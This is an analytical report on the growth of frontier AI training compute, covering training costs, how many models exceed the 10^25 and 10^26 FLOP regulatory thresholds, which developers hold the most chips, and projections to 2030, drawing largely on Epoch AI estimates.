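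The close match in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks. The dashboard does not state which models or years its 3.5x covers. The 1.49x describes all AI chips sold since 2023. Their operations per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100.

Comparing Grok 4 with GPT-4 gives a similar result. Grok 4 cost an estimated $490 million to train, about 12 times as much as GPT-4, and used about 25 times as much compute. Operations per dollar therefore doubled in 28 months, growing a little under 1.4x a year, while spending grew 2.9x a year. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for roughly three-quarters of the growth in compute in each of these comparisons. In the hardware breakdown, more chips and longer runs account for a similar share, 73%.

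Training costs have grown 2.4x a year, faster than the cost of the clusters, which rose 1.9x a year from 2019 to 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* attributes the difference to longer runs and rising staff costs. Longer runs are enough to explain it, since training time grew 1.4x a year and 1.9x times 1.4x is 2.7x. Staff costs can't contribute to the difference, because the 2.4x figure covers only hardware and energy. For the full cost of developing a model, which does include staff, Cottier and colleagues estimated that staff made up 29% to 49% of the total for GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B.

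The largest developers can now afford much bigger training runs than Grok 4's. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At the third-quarter rate, it spends the estimated cost of training Grok 4 every five days, though these totals also include research and serving customers. Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x.

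## How many models pass 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and who trains them

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and it has not published a newer total. Its August 2026 data list three models above 10^26 FLOP, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The true numbers are almost certainly higher, because developers have since released many strong models without disclosing enough to estimate their training compute.

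People count models above these two levels mainly because laws use them. The EU's AI Act presumes that models above 10^25 FLOP pose systemic risk, and its extra duties for them have applied since August 2025. President Biden's executive order set a threshold of 10^26, which lapsed when President Trump revoked the order. The AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule from January 2025, used the same number to define "controlled models", as Kumar and Manning note. The framework is not in force either, since the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it. The 10^26 threshold remains in California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

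### How Epoch AI found the 33

Epoch AI looked at recent releases from leading developers, top scorers on benchmarks and leaderboards, and the most-downloaded large models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It reviewed every recent release from seven companies with enough hardware for a training run of this size: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. It checked other developers more briefly.

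To catch large models from lesser-known developers, it looked for any language model that scored at least as well as the weakest of three models known to be above the threshold (the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra). For Chinese models, it used two Chinese leaderboards and a lower cutoff, checking every model that beat those trained with just under 10^25 FLOP, such as Llama 3 70B.

This search works well for models that are good for their size. It would probably miss a mediocre model trained with 10^25 FLOP, unless the developer published its training details.

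The list is meant to count training runs rather than releases, so the many fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 405B count once. But it counts GPT-4o, o1 and o3 separately, although Epoch AI thinks OpenAI likely built o1 and o3 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o itself, the list counts one pretraining run three times and the total should be 31. The list also includes Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training when Epoch AI made its estimate.

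Another 22 models are probably below 10^25 FLOP, but Epoch AI could not confidently rule them out. Some have estimates whose range includes 10^25, while others have no estimate but rank high on leaderboards and come from developers with a lot of hardware. If all 22 belonged on the list, it would have 55 models.

Of the 33 models, 25 have a compute figure, and six of those are at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP or less, close to the 10^25 threshold. The six include every listed model from Huawei, Inflection AI and the Saudi oil company Aramco. If those six figures were 25% too high, these three of the twelve developers would have no models on the list.

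### Who trained them

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic trained 19 of the 33 models. American companies trained 26 in all, and Chinese companies trained four. The table also gives counts under stricter standards of evidence. The middle column leaves out the eight models for which Epoch AI gives no figure and the seven whose figures come from benchmark scores alone. The last column includes only the estimates that Epoch AI calls high-precision.

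| Developer | Country | All models | With a figure not from test scores alone | High-precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Google | US | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Anthropic | US | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Meta | US | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| xAI | US | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Inflection AI | US | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Nvidia | US | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | China | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| ByteDance | China | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Huawei | China | 1 | 1 | 1 |
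| Mistral | France | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **33** | **18** | **9** |

The three companies with the most models have no high-precision estimates, and their share falls from 58% of the full list to 28% of the middle column. All eight models without a figure come from OpenAI or Google. Epoch AI listed them mainly because they perform well and their developers had the hardware. This is reasonable, but it favours companies already known to be large.

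Imputation could have the same effect, since it tends to overstate the compute of newer, more efficient models. Epoch AI seems to have lost some confidence in those figures. Its August 2026 table has no compute value for four of the seven models (Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo), and it lowers the estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 3.6 × 10^25 to 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

Omissions probably make Chinese developers' share look smaller than it is. The 22 uncertain models include two leading Chinese video generators, Kling and Seedance. The concentration is still real, since even among the 18 models in the middle column, American companies trained 12.

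The list also stops in mid-2025. During 2024, developers announced an average of roughly two models a month above 10^25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, the total would have passed 60 by the end of September 2026. This estimate is crude and probably low, because a run of this size gets cheaper every year.

### The models above 10^26

Only one model, Grok 3, is above 10^26 FLOP in both the mid-2025 list and the August 2026 table.

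| Model | Developer and release | Mid-2025 list (FLOP) | August 2026 table (FLOP) | Label in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI, July 2025 | not yet released | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI, February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^26 | Likely |
| Grok 3 | xAI, February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 3.5 × 10^26 | Likely |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic, May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | no figure | Unknown |

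The biggest change is to the estimate for GPT-4.5. The imputed figure looked too low given the evidence on OpenAI's hardware, and Epoch AI has now raised it sixfold, to the middle of the range that evidence allows. Epoch AI also estimates 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5, a figure it labels Speculative. GPT-5 would therefore pass the European threshold but not the Californian one.

The labels alone don't guarantee that any of the three models is above 10^26. A "Likely" value can be off by a factor of ten, so Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 could both be below 4 × 10^25, though the evidence about their training clusters makes errors that large improbable.

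GPT-6 Astra is probably a fourth model above 10^26 FLOP. Infobae's report implies that its training used at least 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, if the reported numbers of chips and days are right. Epoch AI gives no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 or Meta's Muse Spark, any of which might be above 10^26. The list of known models depends heavily on how much each company has disclosed. xAI trained two of the three known models, and it has said more about its clusters than its rivals have.

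### Countries, companies and universities

The American share of models is larger at higher compute thresholds. The three counts in this table come from different dates, so they don't show a trend over time.

| Threshold | Date of count | Models | United States | China | Elsewhere or multinational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | April 2024 | 81 | 43 (53%) | 19 (23%) | 19 (23%) |
| 10^25 FLOP | mid-2025 | 33 | 26 (79%) | 4 (12%) | 3 (9%) |
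| 10^26 FLOP | August 2026 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The first row comes from Rahman and colleagues. By September 2025, the split by country above 10^23 FLOP was much the same, with over half of the models from the US and about a quarter from China, according to Epoch AI. The European Union had 45 models and the United Kingdom had 41, up from six in April 2024. New British developers are unlikely to explain the UK's increase. A more likely cause is a change in how Epoch AI assigns Google DeepMind's models, which it had counted as multinational.

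Companies develop most of the models at every size. Of the 81 models above 10^23 FLOP, companies alone developed 71, companies and universities together developed six, universities alone developed two, and government institutions developed two. A run of 10^23 FLOP cost hundreds of thousands of dollars in late 2023, which a well-funded university group could just about raise. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions, and none of the twelve developers listed at that size is a university. However, Epoch AI credits Tsinghua University jointly with Z.ai for some later models in the GLM series, so universities may have contributed to runs of this size.

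The largest Chinese training runs use far less computation than the largest American ones. In the parts of the August 2026 data that cover recent flagships, the largest Chinese model is Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, at an estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP (rated Speculative), 33 times less than Grok 4. ByteDance's Doubao-pro, on the older list, has a better-documented estimate of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 20 times less than Grok 4. At 5x a year, a twentyfold gap equals nearly two years of growth.

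More Chinese models are reaching the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, however. Epoch AI puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% short. This estimate matches the pretraining formula, so it appears to leave out reinforcement learning. In DeepSeek's previous generation, the reasoning model R1 took 6% more computation in total than its base model, V3. The same increase would put V4-Pro at 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would have needed only 16 trillion training tokens to pass 10^25 FLOP, and the company had already used about 30 trillion for Kimi K2.5.

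### Which developers have the most compute

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much computing power five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. This is better evidence of who could train the next large model than counts of finished models, which are weak evidence. The estimates cover research, training and serving users, and are given as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

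| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The estimate for OpenAI is the best supported. The company disclosed that the electrical power of the data centres it uses grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this power into a number of chips by assuming that OpenAI's purchases followed Nvidia's sales mix. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 gives 1.64 million chips, close to the first result.

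The estimate for Anthropic starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of power capacity. OpenAI is a rival and so not a neutral source. According to the memo, Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but its reported cloud bill that year was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have expanded late in the year or paid less for its chips, which would explain the gap. The intervals for Google and Meta are wide because it is not known how each company divides its chips among its AI lab, its advertising systems and, at Google, its cloud customers.

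These five developers trained 23 of the 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. Of the three known models above 10^26, xAI trained two and OpenAI trained one, although xAI had the least compute of the five developers. Google DeepMind had two and a half times as much as xAI, so it has probably trained a model above 10^26 too, but none of its models has a published estimate that high.

A rough calculation suggests that compute was no obstacle for any of them. At 40% utilization, an H100 performs about 1.2 × 10^22 operations in a year, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 8,000 H100s for a year or 32,000 for three months. The five developers together had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI put roughly a tenth of its spending into final training runs in 2024. If the five developers used a tenth of their compute this way, they could do about 76 runs of 10^26 FLOP a year, or 15 the size of Grok 4.

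The five probably do not control most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in service at the end of 2025, assuming chips enter service three months after sale. On that basis, the five used about 38% of them. If the delay is six months, the total drops to 12 million and their share rises to about half.

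Their share is likely to grow. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2025, while the world's total tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together held 20% of the total and their computing power kept growing a third faster than the world's, they would hold about 80% within five years. The order among the five may already have changed, since Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

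### Projections to 2028 and 2030

Two forecasts from spring 2025 estimate how many models will pass each threshold. Epoch AI started with the size of the largest training run, which it calculated from hardware cost, computing power per dollar, and run length. Its starting values were a cluster worth about $3 billion, $24,000 to $48,000 per H100 including servers and networking, and a run of 100 days. At $36,000 per chip and 40% utilization, those inputs give 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the current estimate for Grok 3.

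Epoch AI estimated the training compute of the other models from the historical spread. It measured how far each notable model since 2010 fell below the largest, then adjusted the spread so that a chosen number of models were within a factor of ten of the largest. For each model it expected in a given year, it drew a random value from the adjusted spread, and then counted how many models passed each threshold.

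Three of the six inputs vary between scenarios. In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters they are already building and then stop increasing their investment. In the aggressive one, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy within a decade.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run, 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
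| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of those, within 10x of the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| First model above 10^28 FLOP | 2029 | 2028 | 2027 |

Some of the median scenario's published inputs are inconsistent with each other. The scenario is meant to continue the trend of training compute growing 4.6x a year, with investment growing about 3x a year. But investment that rises from $3 billion at the start of 2025 to $200 billion in 2030 grows only about 2.3x a year. Combined with hardware that improves 1.3x a year and training runs that lengthen 1.13x a year, that makes compute grow 3.4x a year. Part of the explanation may be that Epoch AI cut the 2030 figure from $300 billion because the total power demand looked too high.

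The mismatch has a limited effect on the count. In the median scenario, a run of 10^26 FLOP will be far below the frontier by 2030, and the count depends more on how many models companies release and how widely their sizes vary than on the size of the largest. Using the spread in sizes from 2010 instead of 2017 can change the count by a factor of two.

Epoch AI also tested its approach on past data. Using only models up to 2022, it predicted the number of new models above each of four high thresholds in 2024, and was off by five on average. A forecast starting from 2019 was off by 8.5. Both forecasts extended the trend in compute, so they did not test the investment scenarios.

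Kumar and Manning used a different method, based on the regular pattern they found in how each year's compute divides between large and small models. They forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. There were 33 in mid-2025, so reaching the low end would take 1.7 new models a month, slightly fewer than developers announced in 2024, and reaching the high end would take 6.5 a month. The low end looks cautious because it requires no increase over the 2024 pace.

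Epoch AI's forecast for 10^26 is harder to judge. Its median was ten models by the start of 2026, rising above 20 by autumn. Epoch AI's own data contain three, fewer than even the forecast's conservative figure for the start of 2027. But the forecast covers all models that would qualify as notable, including those whose compute can't be estimated, and most of the candidates have no estimate. The leading companies had easily enough hardware for 20 such runs in a year, so the forecast may well be right, but nobody outside the companies can confirm it.

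In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues wrote that the largest models would pass 10^26 FLOP that year if compute kept growing 4x annually. The first model known to do so was Grok 3, in February 2025, slightly later than predicted.

### A fixed threshold or a moving one

Any fixed threshold will cover more models every year. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 10^25 FLOP was about half the compute of the largest training run. Now 10^25 is 2% of the compute used to train Grok 4, and 10^26 is 20%. If the largest run keeps growing 5x a year, 10^26 will be less than 1% of the largest run two years after Grok 4.

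In Kumar and Manning's pattern, each tenfold range of sizes below the largest run contains about the same number of new models. The table compares how fast models would accumulate above a fixed threshold and above one set at 10% of the largest run. Both counts are based on ten new models a year in each range and a largest run that starts at the fixed threshold and grows 5x a year.

| Year | Largest run ÷ fixed threshold | New models above the fixed threshold | Total above it | New models above 10% of the largest run |
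|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| 2 | 25 | 14 | 21 | 10 |
| 3 | 125 | 21 | 42 | 10 |
| 4 | 625 | 28 | 70 | 10 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 35 | 105 | 10 |

With a fixed threshold, the number of models newly passing it grows by seven every year even though companies release no more models than before, while with a moving threshold it stays at ten. Epoch AI expects roughly this pattern in practice. Historically, a median of three models a year have been within a factor of ten of the largest training run. Epoch AI's median scenario has 11 such models in 2030, compared with a total of 235 above 10^26 FLOP.

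A regulator with limited staff might prefer the moving threshold, but someone would have to know the size of the largest run. Ten percent of Grok 4's training compute is 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold at that level would cover Grok 4, Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 among the models with estimates in Epoch AI's August 2026 table. If GPT-6 Astra took 10^27 FLOP to train, the threshold would double to 10^26 and GPT-5 would no longer be covered. A developer planning a run could not be sure which rules would apply, because that would depend on what its competitors released in the meantime.

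A moving threshold would also exempt increasingly capable models from regulation. Epoch AI cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance by 1.8x to 5.3x a year. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 149.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and Grok 4 scores 147.1. The intervals overlap, so the two are best treated as equally capable, but DeepSeek's model came nine months later and used about a fiftieth of the training compute. It might just exceed the present European threshold, but it would fall far below one set at a tenth of the largest run's compute.

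## Whether growth at the frontier has slowed since GPT-4

The largest known training runs kept growing about 4x a year after GPT-4, at least until xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. The compute used to train the best-performing models grew much more slowly in that period, and GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. Only rough outside estimates exist for 2026. They suggest that developers are still training larger models, though probably somewhat smaller ones than the old trend predicts.

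### The largest models and the best ones

From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Grok 4, training compute rose 24-fold in 2.3 years, or 3.9x a year. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, it rose 4.4x a year by Epoch AI's current estimate. Both rates are close to the 4.2x a year that Epoch AI measured at the frontier since 2018, so neither shows a slowdown. The estimates are uncertain, and if the Grok 4 figure is off by 3x in either direction, the rate from GPT-4 to Grok 4 could be between 2.4x and 6.3x a year.

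Measuring between release dates probably makes growth since GPT-4 look too fast. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalls that GPT-4 finished training around August 2022, seven months before its release. If xAI finished training Grok 4 in June 2025, a month before releasing it, training compute grew only 3.1x a year between the two finishing dates. Trend lines have to use release dates because developers rarely publish finishing dates.

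The trend is different for the best-performing models. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5 was trained with 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about three times GPT-4's total, which implies growth of 1.6x a year. Most leading models released between the two, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute.

During those years, the largest models were often not the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was trained with well over three times as much computation as GPT-4, but according to Epoch AI it did not clearly beat the top models from other companies. The publication Transformer reported that Grok 4 wasn't markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Lohn, who had found a slowdown in the older data, told Transformer that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result".

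### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Epoch AI attributes the reversal mainly to new reasoning methods, which made tripling post-training at least as useful as tripling pretraining, while requiring far less additional compute. For a model with 100 units of pretraining compute and 1 unit of post-training compute, tripling pretraining takes another 200 units, while tripling post-training takes another 2.

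This doesn't explain why OpenAI used a smaller base model, since it could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that experiments on a large model take too long and cost too much. In reinforcement learning, a model works through many practice tasks, and one with a tenth as many active parameters can make roughly ten times as many attempts on the same budget. OpenAI also needed good post-training data, which takes time to design and collect.

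OpenAI had little time, because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. GPT-4.5 was probably an earlier attempt at GPT-5. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. A smaller base model is also cheaper to serve, but Epoch AI doubts that this was decisive, because OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one.

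A shortage of chips also limited what OpenAI could do. By You's estimate, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 GPUs. Tying up around half of them for three months would have been "pretty irresponsible", he said. The shortage explains why GPT-5 did not use 100 times GPT-4's compute, but not why it used less than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI already had the hardware for a run the size of GPT-4.5's. The low cost and fast returns of post-training better explain the drop from GPT-4.5, though Epoch AI inferred OpenAI's reasons from outside the company.

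Epoch AI expected the saving in compute to be temporary. If post-training starts at 1% of pretraining compute and grows tenfold every four months, it equals pretraining after eight months. Tripling it then doubles the compute for the whole run. Epoch AI therefore forecast in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It added that a lack of good pretraining data or of practice tasks for reinforcement learning could prevent this.

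### What is known about the 2026 models

GPT-6 Astra probably confirms that forecast. OpenAI called the model's training its largest run ever and said it used more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate site in Texas (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). On the website Spyglass, Siegler quotes Aidan Clark of OpenAI as saying that this number was used for pretraining. Brockman declined to discuss the model's size or architecture.

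Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, identified the chips. He wrote on X that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than about 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. A Blackwell chip's peak speed is about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits, some 2.5 times an H100's. Using Infobae's 90 to 120 days and a utilization of 30% to 50%, the total is:

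100,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × (90 to 120 days) × (0.3 to 0.5) = 5.8 × 10^26 to 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP

Even the low end of the range is above the estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. If OpenAI used 8-bit numbers throughout, the range doubles to between 1.2 × 10^27 and 2.6 × 10^27.

The length of the run is the least certain input. *GPT-6*, a page on the commentary site LifeArchitect, gives approximate dates of January to July 2026 for Astra's pretraining. In six months, 100,000 chips would perform between 1.2 × 10^27 and 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP at 16 bits, but OpenAI may not have used all the chips for the whole period.

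Anthropic's Mythos models may have been as large. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in the essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, speculated that Mythos took around 10^27 FLOP, based on Anthropic's total supply of compute. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov (2026) estimated 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for Mythos 5 and thought GPT-5.5 might have used as much.

A calculation in *My picture of the present in AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives the same number. It assumes that a leading company had one to two gigawatts of compute in late 2025 and used 300 megawatts of it for one training run. That would power about 200,000 H100s or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, and either set could perform 4 × 10^20 8-bit operations per second. Three months at 40% utilization gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. With 16-bit numbers, the same chips would perform about half as many operations.

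These estimates describe what a company could have trained, and nobody outside the company knows how much of its hardware it used. OpenAI says Astra was its first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, so it can't have trained GPT-5.5 on 200,000 H100s, though it could have reached the same speed with 80,000 Blackwell chips. If GPT-5.5 took 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, Astra took more, which would require 8-bit training or a longer run than Infobae reported.

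On these figures, the best model is again among the largest. Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index in September 2026 with 166 points, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Astra used roughly 9 to 20 times as much training compute as GPT-5, released 13 months earlier. The slow growth of the best models between 2023 and 2025 therefore looks temporary, although this conclusion rests on one speculative estimate and one reconstructed estimate.

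### Extending the trend from GPT-4 to December 2026

The start of December 2026 is 3.72 years after GPT-4's release. At 4x and 5x a year, the largest run would then be:

2.1 × 10^25 × 4^3.72 = 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP

2.1 × 10^25 × 5^3.72 = 8.4 × 10^27 FLOP

Grok 4 has the largest training compute listed in Epoch AI's database, at one-seventh of the first projection and one-seventeenth of the second. This comparison exaggerates the shortfall because Grok 4 was released in July 2025 and the projections are for December 2026. The table therefore gives the projection for each model's release date.

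| Model | Released | Estimate (FLOP) | Projection at 4x | Projection at 5x | Growth per year since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^26 | 4.9 × 10^26 | 4.4x |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 5.2 × 10^26 | 8.8 × 10^26 | 3.9x |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 5.9 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^27 | 1.6x |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 (Nesov) | 1.9 × 10^27 | 3.9 × 10^27 | 3.6x |
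| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 0.6–1.3 × 10^27 (16-bit) | 2.6 × 10^27 | 5.6 × 10^27 | 2.6x–3.3x |

Grok 4 was almost exactly on the 4x line when it came out. Mythos 5 was only about 30% below the line, if Nesov's figure is right. Astra was below the line by a factor of 2 to 4.5, unless OpenAI trained it at 8 bits or for longer than four months.

OpenAI's model names no longer track the old increases in training compute, which were about 100x per generation. At that rate, GPT-6 would have used 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4. Astra probably used 28 to 62 times as much as GPT-4, which is less than one generation's increase at the old rate.

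### Slowdown, secrecy or compute used elsewhere

Secrecy explains much of the gap between Grok 4's training compute and the projections. Epoch AI has no figures for the strongest 2026 models, so its record for the largest run would be the same even if several companies had exceeded it. Estimates of around 10^27 FLOP for Mythos suggest that at least one company has.

A secret training run could have met the 4x projection for December, but it would have been hard to hide. It would have needed 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP, which takes about 1.1 million H100-equivalents running for 100 days at 16-bit precision and 40% utilization. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2, has 1.5 million, according to Epoch AI. Meeting the 5x projection would take about 2.4 million, more than any known data centre has. At 8-bit precision, either run would need half as many chips, which makes a secret run more plausible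 but still unlikely.

There is better evidence that OpenAI's own largest runs have grown more slowly than 4x a year. According to leaked details, GPT-4 was trained on 25,000 A100s with a combined peak speed of 7.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. Astra's 100,000 Blackwell chips reach 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which is 32 times as fast, or growth of 2.7x a year between the two releases. To keep up 4x growth, OpenAI would have had to run its chips almost four times as long for Astra, or gain the same factor from lower-precision arithmetic and higher utilization.

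OpenAI had enough chips for larger runs. Its total computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. If that pace continued, it grew about eightfold between the releases of GPT-4.5 and Astra, while the compute of the largest run grew only 1.5- to 3.4-fold, assuming 16-bit training. Even if OpenAI trained Astra at 8 bits, that run probably used a smaller share of the company's compute than GPT-4.5 did.

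Experiments account for some of the rest. Epoch AI cites projections that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, the year it released GPT-5, which used less training compute than its predecessor. According to Transformer, one estimate is that OpenAI used 44% of its compute to serve users. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI was "so compute bottlenecked" that it had to focus on fewer things, and he gave the cancellation of the video model Sora as an example.

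More reinforcement learning, by contrast, can't reduce training compute, because the usual total includes it. But it can make an outsider's estimate too low if the estimate covers only pretraining. The range for Astra may be too low for this reason, since Clark gave the figure of 100,000 GPUs for pretraining and OpenAI may have used other chips for the later phases.

Moving chips to experiments and users would therefore explain a slowdown in the largest runs, and isn't evidence against one. Training compute has most likely kept rising, to around 10^27 FLOP, with secrecy hiding the increase. OpenAI's largest runs have probably fallen behind the 4x line because the company found better uses for many of its new chips. It is much less clear that growth in the largest run across all companies has slowed, because Nesov's estimate for Mythos 5 is within the usual error of the line.

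### The supply of chips and data centres

According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. The earlier rate reflected a rush for Nvidia's H100 after OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

This rate is for sales of new chips. The total stock in service can grow faster for a while, and it tripled worldwide in 2025. If sales keep growing 2.5x a year, growth in the stock will gradually fall to the same 2.5x, because recent purchases make up most of the total. Epoch AI also found some evidence that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, arrives in volume. By contrast, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of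 2 million H100s.

Training compute can outgrow the supply of chips for several years because a single run uses a small share of them. Astra's chips equal about 250,000 H100s, or 1.6% of the 16 million in service at the end of 2025. If the stock of chips grows 2.5x a year and run length stays constant, compute that grows 4x a year needs a share of the stock that grows 1.6x a year. The largest run would then use 10% of the world's chips after about four years, or in under three if compute grows 5x a year. A developer might stop well before that point, since it also needs chips to serve its customers.

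Individual clusters have grown faster than chip sales. GPT-4's cluster reached 7.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s in 2022. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, the size of xAI's Colossus in September 2024, reaches about 10^20 FLOP/s, roughly 13 times as much. Huang said there were plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for Astra's successor. If those are Blackwell chips, they would reach 10^21 FLOP/s, another tenfold increase. Both increases are close to a growth rate of 12x every two years, or about 3.5x a year.

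At 40% utilization, 400,000 Blackwell chips would complete 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days using 16-bit numbers. That matches the 4x projection for December 2026, but OpenAI would be unlikely to finish such a run before 2027, and the projection rises to about 7.6 × 10^27 by mid-June of that year. OpenAI could get close to that figure with 8-bit numbers.

The largest single sites may grow in bursts. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, while Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a doubling time of ten months for power capacity. Computing capacity grows faster than power capacity because chips are becoming more efficient. Colossus 2 now has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than the 1.2 million or so that the seven-month trend gives for November 2026.

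Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027 and a return to trend around the end of that year, according to posts collected in *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. It expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, compared with 4.6 million on the trend. A developer that wants a much larger training run in early 2027 may therefore have to use more of an existing site, train for longer or connect several sites.

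### Who expects a return to trend and who expects slower growth

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that training compute would probably return to its old growth rate, because developers could not keep scaling post-training at their current pace for much more than a year and their supply of chips kept expanding. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, also expected larger pretraining runs. He wrote on X that reasoning still offered many easy gains, and that scaling up pretraining would resume once further gains from reasoning cost as much as gains from pretraining. Rohan Pandey, another former OpenAI researcher, thought that people had declared pretraining over before data centers such as Stargate and Colossus 2 were ready.

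The 2026 models support the direction of these predictions. If Mythos really took around 10^27 FLOP, You seems to have been too cautious, because he expected no pretraining run of that size before 2027. He was more likely right about the long-run pace. Training a model 100 times larger every two years would require developers to increase capacity tenfold each year, which he called unrealistic. Doing so every three years would require about a 4.6-fold increase each year, which he thought might be feasible.

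Nesov expects fast growth to continue until about 2028 and then slow. He projects that the largest pretraining run will grow from 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026 to 2 × 10^28 in 2028, or 3.9x a year, and then to 2.2 × 10^29 in 2031, or 2.2x a year. He relies on plans for much larger sites, and assumes that Anthropic will go from about 3 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2026 to 10 gigawatts a year later.

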